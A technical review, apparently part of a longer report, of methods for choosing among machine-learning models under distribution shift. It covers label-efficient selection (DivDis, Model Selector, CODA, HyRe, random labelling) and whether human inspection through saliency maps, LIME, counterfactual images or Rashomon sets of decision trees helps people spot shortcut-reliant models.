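Labelling only the inputs on which two classifiers disagree doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. In the worked case, the classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs, and the better one is right on 15% of all inputs within that group. On the other 80% they could both be right or both be wrong, so the better one's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Following Carbone's advice to confirm on deployment data that a model works at all therefore still requires labelling some randomly drawn inputs.

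### Training models to disagree

The calculation assumes that the pool contains a model that performs well in deployment. Models trained in the usual way often share the same shortcut, in which case labelling more examples won't help a person find a better one. Lee and colleagues proposed Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis) for underspecified data. It builds a pool of models whose predictions differ on the deployment data.

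DivDis trains one network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which works as a separate classifier. The training uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, and minimises

$$\sum_i S_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} M_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i R_i ,$$

where $i$ and $j$ number the heads and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the last two terms. $S_i$ is the ordinary classification loss of head $i$ on the source data, so every head has to fit the source. The other two terms apply to the target data:

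$$M_{ij} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big), \qquad R_i = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction of head $i$ on a target input, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. $M_{ij}$ is the mutual information between heads $i$ and $j$, which is zero when their predictions are independent.

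Pushing the heads' mutual information towards zero encourages them to use different features. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could learn that grass means cow while another gave the opposite answer on every target picture, still looking only at the grass. Those heads would disagree completely, but their mutual information would be high because each one's answer would reveal the other's. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of answers close to a chosen mix $p(y)$, such as the one in the source data. This stops a head from lowering the mutual information through a shortcut such as calling every animal on the farm a camel.

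After training, DivDis ranks the target inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top-ranked inputs, and DivDis selects the head that gets the most of them right. The default is two heads and 16 labels. Lee and colleagues also tried labelling random target inputs, which people can do before any model exists, and choosing a head by looking at maps of the image areas it uses.

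Lee and colleagues' best-known result is that DivDis achieved higher worst-group accuracy with 4 target labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. The test used altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. For Waterbirds, they removed every water bird on land and every land bird on water from the source data, so the background predicted the label perfectly. One fine-tuning method trained on the source data plus the labelled examples from the missing groups. The other trained on the source data, then refitted only the network's last layer on a labelled set balanced across groups.

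The comparison counts only labels, but DivDis also trained on unlabelled target pictures in which bird and background did not always match. Neither of the other two methods could use these pictures. The source data also contained a perfect shortcut, the situation DivDis was designed for. A developer with no unlabelled data from the deployment setting could not repeat the result.

Most of DivDis's gain came from its training stage. On the altered Waterbirds data, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. When Lee and colleagues applied the same selection step to two independently trained networks, worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, hardly better than the 34.8% from averaging two such networks. Even a perfect choice between the two would have left a bad model in use.

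DivDis gained less on more natural problems. In a collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. On the unaltered CelebA data, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Three other methods scored between 64.4% and 81.1% when tuned with group labels, but 24.4% to 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy, which is all most developers could measure.

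The number of heads matters too. In another test, each image was a grid of four small pictures, and any one of them predicted the label in the source data. Lee and colleagues trained four heads and checked how well the best head for each picture had learned it. The scores were 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%, where guessing would score 50%. If the label in deployment had depended on the hardest picture, none of the four heads would have been useful.

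### Choosing among many ready-made models

Many developers start with existing models, such as saved checkpoints or downloaded models. With dozens of candidates, some disagreements are more useful to label than others, because one input may separate the top two models while another separates only the weak ones. Two recent algorithms choose inputs one at a time, using each label to decide which input to label next.

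*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduces Model Selector, which keeps a probability for each model that it is the best in the pool. All the models start with the same probability. The method assumes that the best model gets any input wrong with a fixed probability $\epsilon$. After each label, it multiplies a model's probability by $1-\epsilon$ if the model was right and by $\epsilon$ if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

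To choose the next input, the method calculates how much uncertainty about the best model would remain after each possible label, averages this over the labels the models predict, and picks the input with the lowest average. If all the models agree on an input, any label changes their probabilities by the same factor, which rescaling cancels, so labelling it doesn't help identify the best model, just as with two classifiers. Once all the available labels have been used, the method returns the model with the most correct answers on the labelled inputs.

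The value of $\epsilon$ determines how much each label counts. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each label multiplies the odds favoring a model that got it right over one that got it wrong by 9, so a lead of two correct answers gives odds of 81 to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the same lead gives odds of only 2.25 to 1. Okanovic and colleagues found that the higher, more cautious values worked better. They set $\epsilon$ without true labels by treating the models' most common answer for each example as correct and testing which value would have picked the best model.

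The method was tested on 18 collections of models, more than 1,500 models in all. Compared with the strongest competing method, it cut the number of labels needed to find the best model by up to 94%. The reduction was at most 72%, and typically about 43%, when the goal was to find a model within one point of the best in every repeated trial. In three of the 18 collections, the method needed more labels than the best competitor.

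Drift, one of those three, is the closest to this report's problem because its models were trained on data that differed sharply from the test data. The procedure for setting $\epsilon$ gave 0.5, at which right and wrong answers count the same, so the method chose examples to label nearly at random. It needed 24% more labels than the best competitor to get within one point.

A single $\epsilon$ does not capture the different kinds of mistake that models make. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called CODA. For each model, CODA keeps a table with one row per true class, estimating how often the model gives each answer for that class. If a person labels a wildlife photograph as a fox, CODA updates every model's fox row, which changes the models' estimated accuracy on all the other pictures that are probably foxes.

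The tables start from the pool's consensus. CODA adds up the models' predicted probabilities for each input, treats the class with the highest total as the true one, and compares each model with it. It blends the result with a generic starting guess, so the consensus does not settle the matter before anyone has labelled anything. From the tables it derives a distribution for each model's accuracy, with density $f_k$ and cumulative probability $F_k$ for model $k$. The probability that model $k$ is the best is

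$$P_{\text{best}}(k) = \int_0^1 f_k(x) \prod_{l \ne k} F_l(x)\,dx ,$$

which adds up, over every possible accuracy $x$, the chance that model $k$ has that accuracy and every other model has a lower one.

CODA then computes the expected information gain of each unlabelled input $x_i$:

$$\text{EIG}(x_i) = \mathcal{H}(P_{\text{best}}) - \sum_c \hat{\pi}(c \mid x_i)\,\mathcal{H}(P^{c}_{\text{best}}).$$

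Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $\hat{\pi}(c \mid x_i)$ is the estimated probability that input $x_i$ belongs to class $c$, and $P^{c}_{\text{best}}$ is what the beliefs would become if the label were $c$. The person labels the input with the largest gain, and the method updates the tables before choosing the next input.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 selection tasks with more than 3,500 models. It needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one point of the best in over half of cases, and fewer than 100 in over 80%. Over the first 100 labels, it had the lowest total regret of six methods on 18 of the 26 tasks.

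On 11 of the 26 tasks, the starting consensus picked a model within about a percentage point of the best without any labels. Labels matter most where the consensus is misleading, and their benefit varies considerably across the four tasks that Kay and colleagues took from WILDS, the collection of practical shifts. The table gives selection regret in percentage points.

| Target data | Source validation | CODA, no labels | CODA, 50 labels | Random, 50 labels |
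|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 9.8 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 4.3 | 11.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Satellite images | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | not available | 4.7 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

On the tissue images, the consensus did much worse than the ordinary validation score, and 50 labels removed nearly all of the loss. Choosing the 50 inputs with CODA or at random made little difference. On the online comments, choosing inputs at random was clearly better.

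Kay and colleagues traced CODA's failure on the comments to unequal class sizes. Toxic comments are rare, but CODA's starting guess treats the classes as more balanced than they are. The problem was worse on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. After 50 labels, CODA's choice was 0.4 points below the best model. After about 70, it switched to a model that gives the same answer for every sentence, and at 100 labels its choice was 56 points below the best.

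These tests judge models by overall accuracy, which may not be what the person choosing cares about. By that measure, the best model on the online comments is 98% accurate on the common class and 54% on the rare one. Someone who worries about a particular region can run the same procedure on inputs from that region alone. In the first section's example, the two models were 60% and 88% accurate in region B. If they disagree on 40% of the inputs there, the bound requires only 13 labelled disagreements from B. The person has to know that region B matters and be able to find inputs from it, and knowledge of the deployment setting helps with both.

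### When random labelling is good enough

Random labelling also did well in a larger comparison. In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs that train image classifiers from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. They added programs built on human-designed methods and trained each program on several samples of the data, which gave 16,977 candidates in 35 pools. These candidates varied more than those in the earlier tests, many of which differed only in their settings or stage of training.

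They then compared ways of choosing from each pool. Some used no labels and scored each candidate on properties of its predictions or internal features, such as how cleanly they fall into clusters. These scores were unreliable even on a single dataset. On an object-counting task, the programs chosen using three of the scores were within 3 points of the best in one group of pools, but 15 and 39 points below it in another.

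Selection with at most 25 labels left much less regret. Random labelling was one of the strongest methods and had the lowest average regret on the pools of human-designed programs. But its regret varied more between runs than Model Selector's, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points compared with 1.7. CODA has no random element, so it gives the same result every time.

Labelling random inputs probably worked well partly because the candidates differed so much. If two models disagree on 40% of inputs and one is 30 points better, the bound requires 30 labels on random inputs, or 11 on inputs where the models disagree. Labelling only disagreements therefore saves just 19 labels. It has a much larger advantage when the candidates are nearly alike, but then choosing the wrong one does little harm.

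CODA and Model Selector also became unstable as labels accumulated. On one task, grading eye damage from diabetes, both found the best model with fewer than 25 labels, but after 40 labels they switched to a model 30 points worse. A person following either method would have had no warning and would have done better to stop early.

Labels used to choose a model are not available for training one. Lin and colleagues therefore compared training on all the labels and selecting a model without any with training on half and using the other half to select. The table shows how many points of accuracy splitting the labels gained or lost compared with training on all of them.

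| Image dataset | Random labelling | Model Selector | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | −4.7 | −2.3 | −2.5 |
| Scenes | −0.8 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Satellite images | −3.5 | −13.2 | −0.9 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | +26.1 | +18.7 | +21.2 |
| Counting objects | −5.8 | −2.1 | −29.1 |
| Driving scenes | +10.0 | 0.0 | +14.6 |

Random labelling lost between 1 and 6 points on the datasets where selection without labels already worked, and gained 10 and 26 points on the two where it failed. Averaged over all six datasets, it gained about 3.6 points, while CODA and Model Selector roughly broke even. Holding back some labels for selection therefore seems a reasonable precaution for a developer who can't tell in advance whether selection without labels will work.

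These experiments are limited evidence about domain mismatch because the programs were trained and tested on images from the same dataset. The difficulty came from a shortage of labels. A developer facing a real shift would have even less reason to trust label-free scores, but the benefit of labeling examples could be much larger or smaller.

### Weighting the models instead of choosing one

After only a few labels, several candidates may be tied or nearly tied, and picking one ignores that the others are almost as likely to be right. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with HyRe, a method that keeps every candidate and adjusts how much each one counts.

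Like DivDis, HyRe uses one network with many heads, up to 100 of them. Each head adds the output of its own fixed random network, which helps to keep the heads different during training. Given a few labelled target examples, HyRe sets the weight of head $k$ to

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

where, for classification, $L_k$ is the number of examples that head $k$ got wrong. The final prediction is the weighted average of the heads' predictions. Suppose three heads make 0, 1 and 3 mistakes on five examples. Their weights are then about 71%, 26% and 4%. The best head dominates, but one unlucky label cannot eliminate a good head.

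The results on domain mismatch are weak. On the tissue images from another hospital, reweighting raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, but the spread between runs was 3.4 points before and 5.3 after, so the gain could be partly chance. Reweighting beat fine-tuning when both used the same 4 or 8 labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels grew. On four other datasets from WILDS, reweighting did no better than a plain average of the heads. Lee and colleagues suggest that none of the heads had the right behaviour for those shifts, in which case no set of weights could produce it.

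HyRe did better when the target was a group of people with particular preferences. Here the heads belonged to a reward model, a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. On a benchmark called RewardBench, the original small model scored 88.4% and a plain average of 100 heads, which needs no labels, scored 87.1%. HyRe scored 86.5% with one labelled comparison from each kind of data, slightly worse than the plain average. It roughly matched the original model with five (88.5%) and slightly beat it with ten (89.7%). The best possible weights, computed from the test answers, would have scored 93.1%, so ten labels per kind of data were too few to find them.

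Fine-tuning a reward model on data about avoiding harm raised its accuracy on such data to 73.3%, but its accuracy on data about helpfulness was only 32.1%. Reweighting the heads towards avoiding harm raised accuracy on harm data only from 50.9% to 57.7%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell by just two points or so. The reweighted model should therefore lose less accuracy if the labelled examples are unrepresentative.

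As in the work by Lin and colleagues, choosing examples strategically had little advantage over choosing them at random. With five labels on RewardBench, random selection gave an accuracy of 87.0%, and the two methods that favoured uncertain examples gave 86.7% and 87.1%. With 40 labels, the better of the two beat random selection by about one percentage point.

### Labels from people and labels from a file

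None of these five studies had a person label examples during model selection. DivDis, Model Selector, CODA and the selection tests of Lin and colleagues all used benchmark datasets that already had correct labels, so when an algorithm requested a label, the program looked it up. HyRe's tests also used stored labels, some of which recorded the preferences of real people, collected beforehand. Kay and colleagues describe a human expert who answers each query, but their experiments used the stored labels instead.

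The figures assume that the labeller is always right, but the inputs on which the models disagree may well be hard for people too. Suppose the labeller in the worked case mislabels 20% of these inputs, independently of the models. The better classifier then appears to be right on $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$ of them, and the bound rises from 24 labels to 67. At a 10% error rate, it rises to 38.

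Labelling mistakes that consistently favour one model are worse than random ones, because extra labels do not cancel them. A pathologist who sees a model's answer before making a diagnosis may lean towards it, and a labeller may be misled by the same background as the classifier. If the labeller sides with the weaker classifier on more than half the disagreements, more labels make the wrong choice more likely. Hiding the models' answers from the labeller would remove one cause of this, but none of the studies tested whether doing so matters.

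The label counts also don't measure how long labeling takes. Model Selector and CODA update their estimates after every answer, so the expert has to be available while the algorithm runs. An expert can label a random sample in one sitting, before the candidate models have finished training. For the online retailer in the first section, each correct answer took a year to arrive, so requesting 24 labels one after another would have taken 24 years. Requesting all 24 at once would have taken one year, but the customers might have changed again by then.

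## Can people pick the better model by looking at how it reaches its answers?

People can sometimes pick the better of two models by looking at what each one bases its answers on. They have succeeded mostly when the shortcut was easy to see or someone had warned them about it. An advantage of this approach is that it needs no labels from the deployment setting. The online retailer in the first section had to wait a year for each correct answer, but a manager there who saw that a model treated discount emails as a sign of leaving might have questioned it as soon as the new promotion began. A farmer whose cows and camels wander freely could reject a classifier on learning that it classifies them by the ground they stand on.

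### Saliency maps and counterfactual images

Researchers have several ways to show a person what a model uses. A saliency map is a copy of the input in which colour marks how strongly each part influenced the answer. If a classifier recognises cows by their background, a faithful map of a cow picture would highlight the grass. Many such maps start from the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradients tend to be noisy, so a method called SmoothGrad averages them over $N$ copies of the picture $x$, each with different random noise $n_i$ added:

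$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x F(x + n_i),$$

where $F$ is the model's score. The option in DivDis of choosing a head by looking at the image areas it uses relies on maps of this general kind.

A counterfactual image is an input altered just enough to change the model's answer. To change the answer from "camel" to "cow", a good generator would replace the sand with grass if the classifier uses the background, or reshape the animal if it uses the shape. Counterfactuals can reveal things that maps miss. Bender and colleagues point out that highlighting parts of a picture does not show that a model depends on an object's size or overall colour, or on the absence of something.

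Both kinds of explanation show which feature a model uses, but not how often the model will be right. On the farm where the background matches the animal in 97% of pictures, a farmer who rejected the background classifier because it "cheats" would lose seven percentage points of accuracy by using the shape classifier instead. People have to combine the explanation with a judgement about the deployment setting, which a local person can supply.

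### Text classifiers that relied on email headers

The best-known positive evidence is ten years old. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which explains single predictions of any classifier without access to its internals. To explain why a classifier labelled a message as atheist, LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum $g$ of the words that remain, choosing the weights to minimise

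$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 ,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on copy $z$, $z'$ records which words that copy still contains, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that closely resemble the original message $x$. The sum may use only a few words, and those words, with their weights, are the explanation. In a check on two simple classifiers whose features Ribeiro and colleagues knew, LIME recovered more than 90% of the features the classifiers relied on.

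A person has time to read only a few explanations, so a second procedure picks documents whose explanations together cover as many of the model's important words as possible.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested model selection with simulated users. They added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other, so it weakly predicted the class. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) until they found pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points. Users therefore could not choose the better model by validation accuracy.

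The simulated user read explanations and marked every artificial word in them as untrustworthy. It then counted how many predictions on the validation data depended on the marked words, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right forest more often than a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. Picking documents for coverage helped most when the user saw only a few. Because the simulated user recognised every artificial word, the experiment shows that the explanations contained the information needed to choose, but not whether a person would notice it.

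The human study used two classifiers that sorted internet newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. Both were support vector machines, a standard type of classifier at the time. One was trained on the original messages, which contain header words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The other was trained after someone had removed many of the features that would not carry over to other text. To find out which worked better outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject.

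| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing the classifier with the higher held-out accuracy would lower accuracy on the web pages by 11.7 points. The participants were workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk who had basic knowledge of religion and no particular expertise in machine learning. Each saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with at most six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The experiment had four versions, with 100 people in each, pairing either LIME or the simpler method with either random or coverage-based choice of documents. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions, and did best with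 LIME and the coverage-based choice.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can pick a model for a new domain better than the validation score does. But the study compared only one pair of classifiers, and the cleaned classifier differed from the other by exactly the sort of word that the explanations displayed, such as "Posting", which anyone can see has nothing to do with atheism. The study also had no group that saw the documents and predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. To fill this gap, Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed the problem.

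People also used the same words to repair a classifier. Crowd workers marked words they thought the worse classifier should ignore, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages, although the workers did not know about the pages. If a developer can retrain, this may be a better use of a person's time than choosing between two flawed models.

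A smaller experiment tested whether people notice when an image classifier relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. However, the same students answered both times and nobody saw explanations from a good classifier, so part of the fall in trust might come from seeing any explanation or from being asked twice.

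### Choosing between two vehicle detectors

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) included the comparison group that the newsgroup experiment lacked, and found no clear benefit from explanations. They trained two image classifiers to detect buses and trains. One learned from correct labels. The other learned from images in which everything labelled a bus or train was really a car, van or truck, so it became close to a car detector.

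The participants had some machine learning experience. Each saw 32 example images with both models' predictions and confidence, then answered 15 questions. In three, they chose which model a company should deploy at a station, depending on whether the company cared more about false alarms or missed vehicles. In the other 12, they saw an image and chose which model was more likely to get it right. Without explanations, people chose correctly 67.8% of the time. The table gives the results for people who saw saliency maps, either with the examples only or with both the examples and the questions.

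| Type of map | Maps with the examples only | Maps with the examples and the questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM, which highlights broader areas | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Artificial "oracle" maps | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of the six results differed significantly from 67.8%. The most surprising was the result for the oracle maps, which Im and colleagues drew by rule so that the difference between the two models' maps always revealed the right answer. They meant these maps as a rough upper limit on what saliency maps could achieve, but participants interpreted even these in widely different ways. Although the oracle maps did not lead to clearly better choices, they did help people describe the models. Of those who saw them, 42% mentioned the weaker model's false alarms on cars and other vehicles, compared with 17% of those without explanations.

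The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. It had 42 participants after one exclusion, or five to seven in each group. Six people answering 15 questions give 90 answers. Even if those answers were independent, a group with maps would have to score about 17 points higher than the group without them to pass the study's threshold for significance. Answers from the same person are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The largest gain in the table (12 points) and the largest loss (19 points) are therefore both compatible with no effect, and also with a sizeable effect in either direction.

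The people without maps had more information than a developer usually has. Anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, so the 32 examples were in effect 32 labelled images, including some on which the models disagreed. The last section's arithmetic suggests that this is often enough to tell two quite different models apart. Explanations might help more in a field such as pathology, where the person can't judge the answers at a glance.

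The two models also differed because of wrong labels in the training data, and both made their predictions on the same kind of photograph. Im and colleagues list distribution shift in deployment among the settings they did not study. In the closest task, their second, people had to say whether blurring part of an image, as bad weather or a worn camera might, would change a model's answer. They were right 56.9% of the time without maps and 54.2% to 68.1% of the time with them, and again no difference was significant.

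In that task, the maps may have distracted people from a simple pattern. When the model found no bus or train in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people who saw no explanations described this pattern, but only 12.5% of those who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps did. One person who saw GradCAM maps decided instead that the model looked for streaks of similar colour.

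### Knowing what to look for

Shortcuts, a common reason why models fail in a new domain, are a different problem from wrong labels. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who does not already suspect it. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

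To check whether a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer switched to the class linked with the signal. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

Adebayo and colleagues then had 200 people assess classifiers of dog breeds. About half of these people had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning that the model might rely on shortcuts. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction. A TCAV score measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag, that someone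 defines with example images. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
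| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations don't help people detect unknown shortcuts, because no unwarned group clearly rejected the shortcut model. Among the warned groups, only the one given TCAV scores clearly rejected it.

The same figures are somewhat more encouraging for choosing between models, because a selector only needs to prefer one model, not reject the other outright. People shown SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the normal model a median rating one point higher than the shortcut model, whether or not they were warned. People shown only predictions did not, and those of them who were warned rated the shortcut model higher. This is weak evidence, because a small change in the underlying ratings can move a median on a five-point scale by a whole point, and the study did not ask anyone to choose between two models.

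Maps can also highlight a feature that the model does not rely on. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the planted tag, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. For dog photographs with a tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so seeing the tag highlighted would not help a person choose between the models. When the shortcut was a blurred background, no mapping method scored above 0.35, even for models that relied on it. Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated this kind of limit in 2016, noting that highlighting patches of an image could not explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone.

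Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measurements were at fault. In a test with artificial maps, a similarity measure of the kind used by Adebayo and colleagues gave perfect maps a score of 1.000 and pure noise a score of 0.965. A measure that scores noise almost as high as perfect maps might well miss real differences between the maps of shortcut models and normal ones.

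Cardozo and colleagues' own method replaces the human reader with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 "shortcut" models that relied on it and 100 models that did not. They trained the second classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on the other 30 of each, where guessing would score 50%. On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, it identified shortcut models from their saliency maps 98.7% to 100% of the time. It did nearly as well on images that lacked the planted signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it, where the researchers could see no clue that a person could use. With flat shapes, it scored 72% to 83%.

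The maps therefore contain more information about shortcuts than people get from them. That does not yet help a person choosing between models, and the reply had no human participants. The second classifier also had an advantage, because it had learned from 70 models with the same shortcut it was looking for. A developer who could build those 70 models would already know the shortcut, so its makers' phrase "unknown spurious correlations" is misleading.

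Anyone who suspects a particular shortcut can use a simpler test, which Adebayo and colleagues used to sort their models. A radiologist who thinks a model relies on the hospital's tag can paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how often the answer changes. This requires no map or labels. Suspecting the tag in the first place is harder, and a person who knows the deployment setting may have an advantage over the developer. For example, someone at a hospital that prints no tags on its X-rays has a reason to ask about tags in the training data.

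### A teacher who approves or rejects altered images

Counterfactual images could help with shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because a generator alters the images and a person only has to judge the results. Bender and colleagues introduced a training method based on this idea, counterfactual knowledge distillation, in 2023 and extended it in 2025. For each training image, a generator produces a version that changes the classifier's answer. A teacher then decides whether the change altered what defines the class. The teacher accepts a change that turned a camel into a cow but rejects one that only turned sand into grass. The rejected image goes into the training set with its original label, "camel". The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged set and repeats the process.

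Each round produces a new version of the model, and someone has to choose among them. Because the validation images may contain the same shortcut, Bender and colleagues choose by what they call feedback accuracy,

$$\text{ACC}_{\text{feedback}} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{total}}},$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of counterfactuals generated from the validation images and $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number that the teacher accepts. If a teacher accepts 12 of 50 altered pictures for one version and 41 of 50 for another, the scores are 24% and 82%, and the second version wins whatever their validation accuracy.

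The teacher needs to know the subject but not machine learning. One test case came from a study of whether chemicals harm rat ovaries, which requires counting follicles of different types under a microscope. Growing follicles have more layers of a certain kind of cell than dormant ones and are usually larger. The first classifier relied on size, so its counterfactuals made the follicles bigger or smaller. A biologist could spot that mistake immediately, but a saliency map highlighting the whole follicle would not reveal it. After retraining, the counterfactuals changed the cells instead, and average accuracy over the four combinations of follicle type and size rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

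However, the teacher in most of the experiments was another neural network, which Bender and colleagues call an oracle. They had trained it on data without the artificial shortcut, and a developer who had such data could train the final model on them directly. Another kind of teacher was a program that checked alterations against a map showing where the relevant features were. A human taught the model in only one experiment, on artificial images in which the label depended on the brightness of a small square and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. One round of this person's feedback improved the model, but less than the oracle's feedback did. A control teacher that answered at random reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

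This experiment had only one round, so there was no series of versions to choose from, and it did not test a person's approval rate as a way of choosing a model. Bender and colleagues also do not report how often feedback accuracy picks the best version when the oracle is the teacher. Their results show that a teacher's corrections improve training, but the selection rule, though sensible, still needs its own test.

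The approval rate also depends on the generator. On tissue images from different hospitals, the method raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with its preferred generator. With three older generators, accuracy did not improve, ending between 48.4% and 55.3%. A generator that tends to make one kind of change, or fails to produce a convincing picture, could lead a teacher to reject a sound model.

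Applying the rule to a large pool of models would take a lot of work. One labeled deployment image can test every model in the pool, but a counterfactual image is made to change a particular model's answer, so people would have to judge a separate set for each model. Judging 20 altered images for each of 100 models would take 2,000 decisions, while the last section's bound requires roughly 320 random labels for the same pool. Saliency maps also have to be judged separately for each model. Inspection therefore suits a shortlist of two or three models better than a large pool.

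### Choosing among simple models that are equally accurate

All of these methods try to explain a model that is too complicated to read. For tables of data, such as loan applications, a developer can often use a model that people can read directly, for example a short decision tree. A very large number of such models may have nearly the same accuracy. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, call these models the Rashomon set. They argue that developers should compute the whole set and let users pick the model that fits what they know.

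Underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues treat as a danger, can be useful here because it lets people choose among models that have similar accuracy but rely on different information. On a dataset of loan applicants, seven types of model had test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. Scrambling the applicants' external risk score raised the prediction loss of one model by 18% and that of another by only 1%. A lender who expects the agency to change the score's formula could choose a model that hardly uses the score, and would lose little or no accuracy on the existing data.

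The definition of the set involves a trade-off between errors and simplicity. For a decision tree $t$ with $|t|$ end points, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, use the cost

$$\text{Obj}(t) = \gamma\,|t| + \text{number of training errors},$$

and the set contains every tree, up to a chosen depth, whose cost is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the lowest possible. Suppose that $\gamma = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and the best tree has 8 end points and 200 errors on 1,000 applicants. Its cost is 280, so the limit is 288.4. A tree with 6 end points and 225 errors costs 285 and is in the set. One with 12 end points and 170 errors costs 290 and is not, although it makes fewer errors. The person choosing should know this, because the limit decides which models they get to see.

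Finding all these trees is hard because even 20 yes-or-no features allow about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth four. PRAXIS, an algorithm by Heile and colleagues, saves time by quickly building one good tree for each possible opening question and discarding the question if that tree exceeds the limit. This can occasionally discard a question for which a better tree would have met the limit, but in their tests PRAXIS found nearly all the trees and ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

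Once the set exists, a program can search it for any property the user can state exactly, such as "does not use the external risk score". People are needed for preferences they can't state in advance. Rudin and colleagues describe interactive tools for this, including TimberTrek, which displayed 1,365 decision trees for one dataset on a single screen. They say people can easily explore sets of hundreds of millions of models if the display is well organised, but they support this with examples of the tools and report no experiment with users.

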